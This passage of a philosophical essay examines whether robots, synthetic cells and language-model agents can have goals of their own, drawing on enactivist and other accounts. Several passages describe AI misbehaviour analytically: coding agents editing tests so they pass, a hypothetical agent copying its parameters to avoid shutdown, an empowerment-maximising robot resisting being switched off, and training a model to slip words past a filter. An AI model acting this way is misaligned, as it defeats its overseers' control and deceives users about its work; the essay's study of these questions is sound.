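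These agents act to keep their variables in range, so they meet the second principle in its weak form. But as with Parisi's thirsty robot, the variables usually don't correspond to any real need. If a programmer resets the hunger variable to its ideal level, the agent lacks nothing, whereas a starving dog given a drug that removes its hunger still starves. Collisions and overheating are exceptions for physical robots, because they can damage the robot whether or not anyone has defined a variable for them.

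### Robots that run on dead flies

*Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes EcoBot-II, a robot with a need for energy that changing its software cannot remove. The robot carried eight microbial fuel cells, and the researchers put one dead fly in each. Bacteria from sewage sludge broke down the food and released electrons, which flowed through a circuit as a current. Capacitors stored the charge until there was enough for the robot to roll a centimetre or two towards a light, measure the temperature and report it by radio. The robot then stopped until the capacitors had filled again.

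The eight flies contained about 701 joules of energy. In the long runs the robot turned 9.5 joules of that, or 1.35%, into useful work, about enough to lift a small apple ten metres. It travelled roughly 2 metres in 11 days. Melhuish and colleagues list 150 moves in 264 hours in their table, or one every hour and three-quarters, although they say in their conclusion that the robot moved about every 14 minutes.

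If nobody fed EcoBot-II, its bacteria would eventually die and the robot would stop for good unless somebody replaced them. The robot therefore had a real need for food, whereas the need a learning agent acts on exists only as a number. But it did nothing to get food. The researchers supplied the flies, moistened the electrodes with artificial seawater every day and added rainwater every week, and the light the robot moved towards had nothing to do with food.

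Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues (2010) describe EcoBot-III, a robot designed to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. It ran for seven days on sludge before a mechanical failure required human help. The breakdown shows that a supply of energy is not enough to keep a machine working. An animal uses energy from food to repair its tissues, and loses that ability when it starves. EcoBot-III used none of its energy to repair its machinery, so it would have worn out however much it ate.

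Froese and Ziemke agree that EcoBot-II is a "microbe-robot symbiosis" and deny that it has its own metabolism. They add that even if such a robot could find all its own food, the limit on its energy would be imposed from outside. This is hard to accept, since no designer decided that bacteria need food. It would be more accurate to say that the limit comes from the bacteria, which were alive before anyone put them in a robot.

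Froese and Ziemke then suggest another way of looking at a robot that really foraged. Without foraging the bacteria would starve, and without the bacteria the robot would have no power to forage. Foraging and the bacteria's metabolism would sustain each other precariously, so perhaps the loop they form would be an autonomous system even though the robot's body was not. But a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charging dock seems to have a similar loop, since it must drive to charge and charge to keep driving, and few enactivists would say it has goals of its own. The organisational approach can exclude both loops, because neither maintains the wheels and motors it depends on. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that they do not yet have a method for identifying an autonomous system in such a network of activities.

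### Bodies that can break and bodies that can grow

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots out of soft materials full of sensors. A soft robot is easier to damage than a metal one and can sense more about its own condition. They hoped that a robot that had to maintain such a body might come to care about what it does and have an equivalent of feelings.

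Damasio defines feelings as expressions of flourishing or distress in mind and body. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) applies this definition to robots and asks what separates a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about it. Softness alone can't explain the difference. A vase is vulnerable because it breaks easily, but it will last for centuries if left alone. Man and Damasio's soft robots would be vulnerable too, but they would be precarious only if they also decayed without their own upkeep.

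Man, Damasio and Neven later tested the benefits of vulnerability in software (*Need is All You Need*, 2022). They built a neural network whose decisions about the objects it classified affected its own computing machinery. They changed over time which labels went with which data, so the network had to keep relearning. The vulnerable network adapted better than one without this feature, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. It also did better when the rate of change varied.

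So a learner can benefit from being exposed to the consequences of its own decisions. The result is weaker evidence about whether the network has a stake in those consequences. Unlike a low score, a bad decision changes how the network computes, but anyone with a saved copy can undo the harm completely.

A project at Columbia University deals instead with the material of the robot's body. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in July 2025) sets two conditions for a robot's metabolism. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts. Its parts are "Truss Links", motorised bars that weigh 280 grams, stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and join at the ends by magnets.

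In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the resulting flat shape crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. Its steps were shorter relative to its length than before, but each took 16 seconds instead of 36. In another demonstration, a robot dropped a dead link and replaced it with one it found.

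According to Columbia Engineering, Wyder says that truly autonomous robots must "physically sustain themselves". His robots do not yet do this, and people operated them from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The links the robots add are also ready-made, with batteries inside. By Kant's standard for a tree's growth, adding such a link only increases the robot's size.

Still, an organism doesn't have to make everything it is made of. People, for example, have to get vitamin C from food. The more serious problem is that the robot's links do nothing to keep one another working. A link in a drawer lasts at least as long as one in a robot, whereas a liver outside a body soon dies. Replacing dead links is a start, because it maintains the robot's shape. A robot that did this without an operator would have a limited form of self-repair.

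### Keeping one's options open

Somebody chose the ideal level of hunger in a learning agent, and it could have been different. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a goal that requires no such choice. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. In a state *s* it is

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

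where *A* is the agent's action, *S* is what it senses next, and *I* is the information that one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might distribute its choices. If chance plays no part, this is simply the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart.

For example, a robot on a grid can sense its position and either move in one of four directions or stay put. In the open it has five possible outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, which leaves three outcomes and 1.58 bits. If someone switches it off, it has one outcome and 0 bits. A robot that maximises its empowerment will leave the corner and try to stop people from switching it off.

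Guckelsberger and Salge explain that an energy level is not enough, because a robot that is switched off can have a full battery and still be unable to do anything. Such a robot has no empowerment, so they treat zero empowerment as the boundary of the agent's viability. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its capacity to continue doing so, and they compare this circularity to autopoiesis.

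But losing control is not the same as losing one's organisation. A patient under deep anaesthesia can't affect anything she senses, yet her metabolism continues, and she usually recovers when the drug wears off. Conversely, a simulated agent that nothing can harm may have a great deal of empowerment. Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment will not "of itself" make an agent's existence precarious, and that they have assumed a boundary between agent and world without showing how the agent produces it.

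Empowerment therefore helps more with the second design principle than with the first. It lets an agent identify changes for the worse using only what its own body can do and sense. Guckelsberger and Salge report that in an earlier simulation, agents that maximised empowerment kept themselves alive during severe energy shortages, although nobody had programmed them to treat death as bad.

They even argue that sense-making doesn't strictly require adaptivity. An agent crossing a narrow bridge in a high wind may have no degrees of health, only being intact or gone, but it can still treat the edge as more dangerous than the middle. The example shows that danger can vary by degree even if damage is all-or-nothing. However, Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity covers an agent's relation to its surroundings as well as its internal states. An agent that moves away from the edge is regulating that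 relation, so it looks more like an example of adaptivity than of its absence.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, combine empowerment with mortality. They call an agent mortal if it can reach states in which it can't continue and nobody resets it, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a failed run starts again. They call an agent vulnerable to the extent that damage reduces the futures open to it. They argue that a mortal and vulnerable agent would try to keep its options open over the long term, and that it might learn to protect other agents' options too, since those agents can widen or narrow its own.

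Christov-Moore and colleagues are proposing future experiments. They limit their claim about agents coming to care for others to "sufficiently interdependent" settings, recognising that this step depends on how much the agents need one another. An agent that protects others only because they are useful has a reason to stop once they no longer are. If the agent is simulated, its mortality is also less than Jonas had in mind, because a programmer could restart the run even if they choose not to.

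### Needs that a designer installed

Enactivists judge a system by its present organisation, not its origin, so the fact that someone installed these machines' needs does not settle whose needs they are. One test is to ask what would happen if the designers changed their minds. If a programmer decides that the ideal level of hunger is 3 instead of 10, it becomes 3. But a robot with a flat battery stops even if its owner decides that the battery doesn't matter. The flat battery is therefore a limit that no longer depends on anyone's wishes, although it limits only what the robot can do, not whether it exists.

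Synthetic biology provides a clearer case. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with only 473 genes. They chose the genes, made the DNA chemically and put it into a living bacterium in place of the original genome. They wanted a cell simple enough to study, so the bacterium has a derived purpose, as a thermostat does. But it also takes in food, builds its own components and dies if it can't, whatever the researchers decide. If natural bacteria have goals of their own because they produce themselves, this one must have them too. An enactivist who denied this would have to give up the claim that present organisation determines whether something has goals of its own.

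The researchers did not make the whole cell, because the new genome took over a membrane and working machinery from an earlier cell. Other scientists are trying to assemble cells from molecules that were never part of an organism. Froese and Ziemke treat work in real chemistry as producing actual instances of self-production, unlike computer models of it. On their view, a cell that people assembled entirely from lifeless ingredients could meet the first design principle as fully as any natural cell. Whether it was also a machine would depend on how we define the word.

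### What each author would require

| Author | What a machine would have to do |
|---|---|
| Jonas | Exist only by continually exchanging its matter with its surroundings |
| Weber and Varela | Produce its own components and its own boundary |
| Di Paolo | Sustain itself, detect when it is drifting towards breakdown and act against the drift |
| Froese and Ziemke | Generate its own identity and regulate its behaviour by limits that follow from it; more may be necessary for agency |
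| Mossio and Bich | Consist of structures that maintain one another |
| Barandiaran and Rama | Have a web of habits that support one another and would fade without use |
| Guckelsberger and Salge | Keep its empowerment above zero in an existence that is already precarious |
| Maturana | Nothing would be enough, since he denied that even organisms have purposes |

The synthetic bacterium meets the requirements set by Jonas, by Weber and Varela, and by Mossio and Bich. None of the robots does. The most direct way to meet these requirements without biology might be a factory whose robots mined the ore, generated the power, and made and replaced every machine in it, including themselves. If the robots stopped, the factory would rust away. If they also detected shortages early and adjusted their behavior, the factory would meet Di Paolo's requirements too.

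Enactivists would then have to say that the factory had its own goal of keeping itself going, even if its builders had wanted only cars. As with the candle flame, anyone who finds that absurd has reason to doubt that self-maintenance is enough for having goals, though it could still be necessary.

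## Large language models and the agents built on them

Large language models lack the kind of needs that engineers have tried to build into robots, but they carry out long tasks that once seemed to require an agent with goals.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. During pre-training it receives a passage such as "Elephants don't play" and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that followed, perhaps "chess", and slightly adjusts the network's billions of parameters to reduce the error. Developers repeat this on a vast amount of text, then train the model on examples of particular tasks. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with ratings from people or automatic checks as the reward. The parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model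 generates one token at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next.

To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it to a program that carries out commands. To fix a bug, for example, the model writes a command to open a file, the program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. It may repeat this loop hundreds of times, keeping notes and testing its work, before it reports that it has finished.

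### Three conditions for agency

The most detailed enactive analysis of these systems comes from Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*. They use three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde had proposed in 2009 as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
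- **Normativity.** Its norms come from this self-maintenance.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of what it does, and regulates its relation to its surroundings by its own norms. When a nurse washes a patient, this may be good for the patient by his own norms, but the action is the nurse's.

A language model fails the condition of individuality because people and their equipment keep it in existence. Running it neither produces nor changes its parameters. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be. The parameters are a fixed set of operations on whatever text arrives, the text keeps changing, and the hardware works the same way whatever it computes. Barandiaran also accepts that a web of habits can make an individual, but unlike habits, a model's parameters don't strengthen with use or weaken without it.

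Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the model fails the condition of normativity because nothing goes wrong for it when its answer is bad, and developers chose the measure of error used to train it. They also say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to check. This argument is weaker, and it fits badly with their report that developers now build planning and self-evaluation into "reasoning" models. A coding agent that runs a test, finds that it fails and rewrites the program has noticed a mistake, at least in the sense of detecting and responding to it. Their first argument, that the model's norms come from its developers, would hold even if models noticed every mistake.

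Barandiaran and Almendros think a large language model only partly fails the condition of interactional asymmetry. A prompt sets it going, and its input then drives it to the next output. But each output becomes part of the next input, so the model can change what drives it, especially when it has tools. An agent that works for a day on one instruction is clearly the source of much of what happens. Barandiaran and Almendros still deny that it acts, because it has no norms of its own to act on. Their verdict therefore depends entirely on self-maintenance, and a critic who doesn't think goals require self-maintenance has little reason to accept it.

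### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". An automaton can carry out complicated operations without human help, but it does not define its own identity or norms. ChatGPT is an interlocutor because it can hold a conversation and because it is an intermediary between its users and the mass of human writing it was trained on.

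Some enactivists distinguish an operation, whose function someone outside the system defines, from an action, whose purpose comes from the agent. The word "task" can refer to either. On this view, booking a flight is an action when a traveller does it and an operation when a model does it, even if the result is the same.

On this account, a task can have a purpose in its structure without the system having that purpose. People wrote the training texts for reasons, which shaped how the texts are organised. The steps of a recipe lead to a cake because a cook wanted one. A model that has learned from many recipes can write a new one whose steps also lead to a cake, so its output is "purpose-structured". Fine-tuning also makes the output "purpose-bounded" by keeping it within limits that people can recognise as appropriate, but the model itself does not want a cake or people's approval.

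The analysis explains why a model's output can look so purposeful, but Barandiaran and Almendros reject the dismissive description of models as "stochastic parrots". They reverse the philosopher Luciano Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" and speak instead of collective intelligence without agency. However, imitation is no longer the only source of structure in a model's output. When developers reward a model for solving problems that a computer can check, it may learn methods that no person wrote down, because training reinforces whatever worked, although people still chose the problems.

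Barandiaran has since applied the analysis to conversation. In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) argue that two people in conversation each bring their own norms, but that only the user has a stake in what an exchange with a chatbot means. They call this "susceptive sense-making". They also suggest that a chatbot that offers less resistance may leave its user with more work. In one study they cite, ChatGPT users announced that they were about to send some files, received a long and useless answer straight away, and learned to word their prompts to prevent this.

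Other writers give the model a larger role, though their views don't require it to have goals of its own. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) holds that the model takes part in generating meaning even though it has no intentionality of its own. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, treats language models as part of extended human agency because they help shape people's purposes and also depend on purposes that people set.

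### Words invented under pressure

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a similar conclusion from the study of language. They argue that language is something people do together, and that no collection of text could capture it. In their view, models lack three features of human language:

- **Embodiment.** Children learn to talk in physical games with their caregivers, and adults can fall back on shared experience when words fail.
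- **Participation.** Speakers steer a conversation together and repair it when it goes wrong. In one study that Birhane and McGann cite, people asked for clarification about once every 84 seconds.
- **Precariousness.** A speaker may lose a friend or be humiliated, but "nothing is risked by ChatGPT" when it generates text.

Birhane and McGann's main example is algospeak. Social media platforms automatically filter or hide posts containing certain words, so users write "unalive" for "dead", "accountant" for "sex worker" and "leg booty" for "LGBT". People invent such words because they need to talk about these things, and the words work because a community with shared experiences can guess what they mean. Birhane and McGann accept that a model could swap words if prompted, but they doubt that it would do so spontaneously to keep a conversation going.

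Algospeak shows that having something at stake can lead people to invent words, but it doesn't show that a stake is necessary. Suppose developers rewarded a model for getting information about deaths past a filter that blocked the word "dead". Outputs that used a substitute would earn more reward, so training would make them more common. The model could end up with a new word without having anything at stake. Birhane and McGann could fairly reply that the word served the developers' purpose, but their objection would then be about whose purpose it served, and no longer about whether a model can invent words.

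*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) turns the three features into conditions that an engineer can check. It defines an artificial system as having "synthetic linguistic agency" if the system meets all three within the same continuing process, and it lists existing systems that it says meet them. Its comparison credits disembodied language agents only with participation. It is unclear whether an engineered risk gives a system a real stake. The same problem arises with the vulnerable network that Man and colleagues built, because restoring a saved copy could undo the network's losses.

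### Ownership and ability

These writers make two claims about language models. The ownership claim is that a model's goals are not its own. The ability claim is that a system without any concern of its own can't tell what is relevant, and so can't do certain things that organisms do. Either could be true without the other, because a system might handle every problem well for someone else without having goals of its own, or have its own goals and be bad at achieving them.

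Jaeger makes both claims in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). His ownership claim is that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a person or organisation, because people supply its objectives, data and computing environment. For the ability claim, he contrasts the "large world" of organisms, where most problems are ill-defined, with the "small world" of algorithms, where somebody has already put everything into a definite form. An organism has to work out what is relevant to a problem before it can solve it. Jaeger argues that no search procedure can do this in general, because limiting the search would require knowing what was relevant, and finding that out would take another search. Organisms avoid this regress because they have to stay alive, which makes some things matter to them. He concludes that true artificial general intelligence is "extremely unlikely" within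 the current framework. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues likewise argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that an organism must settle what is relevant before it can use rules of inference.

Jaeger's own example suggests a reply. He says that a bacterium can distinguish nutrients from toxins because it has evolved mechanisms that do this. These mechanisms respond to the right chemicals, so the bacterium doesn't have to search through everything that might matter. Training could leave a network with such a mechanism too. The regress is a problem for a system that has to work out relevance by explicit search every time, but neither a bacterium nor a trained network has to do that.

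The ability claim is also partly a matter of definition. Jaeger includes setting one's own goals in his definition of general intelligence, so a system without goals of its own would lack it however much the system could do. He allows that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks. To test the ability claim, we have to check whether the particular failures it predicts occur.

### What agents can do in late 2026

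Agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times people on a large set of tasks and estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), the longest horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours.

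The exact figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But the direction is clear. METR added much longer tasks in November, as reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

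Software tasks are a reasonable test of whether an agent can judge what is relevant. A large program may have thousands of files, and a bug report may be vague or wrong. An agent has to decide which files to read, which warnings to ignore and when to abandon an idea. It also has to keep errors from accumulating. Barandiaran and Almendros warned that an agent baking a cake with 98% accuracy could still put eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is about 36%, and for 200 steps it is under 2%. Agents that finish a day's work must make far fewer mistakes than this or correct most of them.

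Several predictions have therefore failed. Jaeger wrote that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous, ill-defined problems or use common sense. Agents routinely deal with such problems, and Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report that models have passed tests of common sense designed to be especially hard for them. Birhane and McGann wrote that models lose the thread of a conversation "with inhuman ease", which they illustrated with an exchange from April 2023, but agents could not finish a day's work if they did this. They also wrote that using a model's output to understand the real world is like navigating with a randomly generated video game, but the code that agents write has to work on real computers, and it often does. Their prediction about algospeak has not failed in the same way, because finishing software tasks doesn't test whether a model would invent a word to keep a conversation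 going.

Jaeger could reply that people worked out what was relevant, because they wrote the training texts, set the tasks and built the tools. That may explain where the ability to tell what is relevant came from, but it doesn't show that the ability is missing. A medical student also learns from other people which symptoms matter, and can then judge this for herself.

A narrower version of the ability claim has more support. In a podcast summarised on Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger discusses the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. METR reported a weakness of roughly this kind in models in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse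 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

However, differences in training explain this pattern better than a lack of concern does. Models have no more concern for software than for philosophy, yet they are much better at software. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can with code, and nobody has a comparable check for a good research idea.

Enactivists say a model's goals are not its own because the model doesn't produce or maintain itself. Finishing longer tasks doesn't change that, so it doesn't count against their claim. An agent might rebuild a company's payment system better than any employee could, but its existence wouldn't depend on whether anyone got paid. Barandiaran and Almendros left open whether a system could complete many-step tasks without genuine agency. If their conditions for agency are right, some systems now do.

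But enactivists can no longer cite the failures of models as evidence that models lack goals of their own, as Barandiaran and Almendros did when they said that models don't notice their mistakes. Enactivists also lose an argument for the importance of concern. If a system without concern can find what is relevant in a large and messy program, much of what people call intelligence doesn't require concern.

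### Goals as whatever best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has that goal and will do what is sensible to achieve it. He called this method of prediction the "intentional stance". We could in principle predict a coding agent's next command from its billions of parameters, but it is far easier to assume that it is trying to make a test pass. If its usual tool stops working, we can expect it to look for another.

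An enactivist will say that such a goal exists only in an observer's description. Dennett had a good answer to this. He imagined Martians who, much like Jonas's divine mathematician, could predict every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone. They would still miss that the broker could have placed the same order by phone, in writing or in many other ways, with the same effect on the market. These different ways of placing an order form a pattern that exists whether or not anybody notices it. Jonas thought that his mathematician lacked the experience of being alive, whereas Dennett's Martians lack only a useful way of grouping what they already know.

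On this view, a system can also have goals that nobody intended. Coding agents have sometimes edited a test so that it passes, instead of fixing the program. The user wanted a working program, and presumably so did the developers, but the agent's behavior is best predicted by assuming that it was trying to get the test to pass. It would be odd to say that this goal belonged to the user or the developers. The goal is still derived under the enactivist definition, because an observer attributes it, but a follower of Dennett would say that the observer has discovered it.

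A harder problem is deciding what has the goal. The same model can help the plaintiff's lawyer and the defendant's lawyer at once, so it would be strange to say it wants both sides to win. Dennett's followers can attribute each goal to a particular run of the model. This works well for prediction, but a run lasts only as long as its task, and its goals may change completely with a new prompt. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks that something must be a lasting individual to have goals of its own. But that requirement does not support self-maintenance in particular, since an agent with a lasting memory and stable aims would also meet it.

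van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a condition of this sort. In their model, an agent's history, abilities and environment always influence its actions and goals, which influence them in turn. They concluded that language models were not agents yet, but that adding a suitable architecture might make them so.

### Goals learned from reward

Another approach is to consider how a system came to behave as it does. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising total reward. On its own, this seems too broad, because an engineer can define a reward for almost anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more careful account of what learning adds.

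Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when a light is on, because pressing it then brings food. Something in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, and comes to control the pressing *because* it indicates this. The rat's own history explains why its behaviour is organised as it is, whereas the part of a thermostat that indicates the temperature controls the heater because an engineer connected them.

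A language model trained on programming problems resembles the rat more than the thermostat in this respect. Something in the network indicates that a test has failed, and that signal comes to trigger a rewrite of the code because rewriting has led to reward. No engineer made that connection. An engineer chose what to reward, but that doesn't make the goal the engineer's, just as our hunger is our own even though evolution produced it.

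The agent that edits a test shows a limit of this account. A system doesn't necessarily pursue what its trainers meant to reward, or even the reward itself. Training strengthens whatever led to high ratings, and several different goals may have produced those ratings.

Losing the ability to learn doesn't remove the goals one already has, so a model could still have goals after training, when it normally receives no more reward. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Leonard still wants to find his wife's killer. An enactivist would say that he has this goal because he is a living person. That may be true, but his amnesia clearly doesn't prevent him from having it.

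The reward-based account gives a better reason than Dennett's to say that a goal belongs to the system, because it is based on the system's own past. But reward, like a robot's value system, doesn't make anything good or bad for the system. A low reward changes a network's parameters during training, but the changed network is not obviously worse off. If having a goal of one's own requires being able to benefit from reaching it, reward alone is not enough.

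### A model that keeps itself running

Suppose an agent reads that its operators will switch it off tonight, and it copies its parameters to another computer. It might do this because it has to keep running to finish its task, because somebody told it to protect itself, or because it learned the behavior from stories in which machines fear being switched off. In each case it would be pursuing its own continuation, and planning for it in a way that no bacterium can.

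An agent that pursued its own continuation as a goal still wouldn't meet the enactive criteria, which require a system to exist only through its own activity. A bacterium does so without planning to survive, because its activity continually rebuilds it. If the agent did nothing, its parameters would remain in a file. As Jaeger points out, people can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it indefinitely without affecting its performance.

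Stopping the computer need not end an agent permanently, even if the agent is the run rather than the file. If somebody has saved the text and the state of the program's tools, the run can resume later where it stopped, as Di Paolo's simulated robot could.

A harder case is an agent that earns money by writing software and uses the money to rent the computers it runs on. Suppose there are no other copies of the agent, and the computers' owner would delete it if the rent went unpaid. Its existence would then depend on its activity. But if someone else paid the rent, the agent would last just as well without doing anything. It therefore fails Di Paolo and Thompson's condition for precariousness, because outside support alone could sustain it. A bacterium, by contrast, has to run its own metabolism even in the richest broth. To meet the condition, the agent would have to be part of a system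 that also made and repaired its computers, like the factory whose robots replace one another. The whole system would then be the individual with goals of its own, and the language model would be only one of its parts.

Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that a model's lack of norms of its own may be a safety feature, since a system that makes its own norms could revolt. Jaeger thinks that an unaligned general AI acting outside its "preconfigured computational environment" is extremely unlikely. But if an agent copied itself to avoid being switched off, having a derived goal would not make it easier to stop. Whether people need to worry about such an agent depends on what it can do, and the claim that its goals are not its own doesn't settle that.
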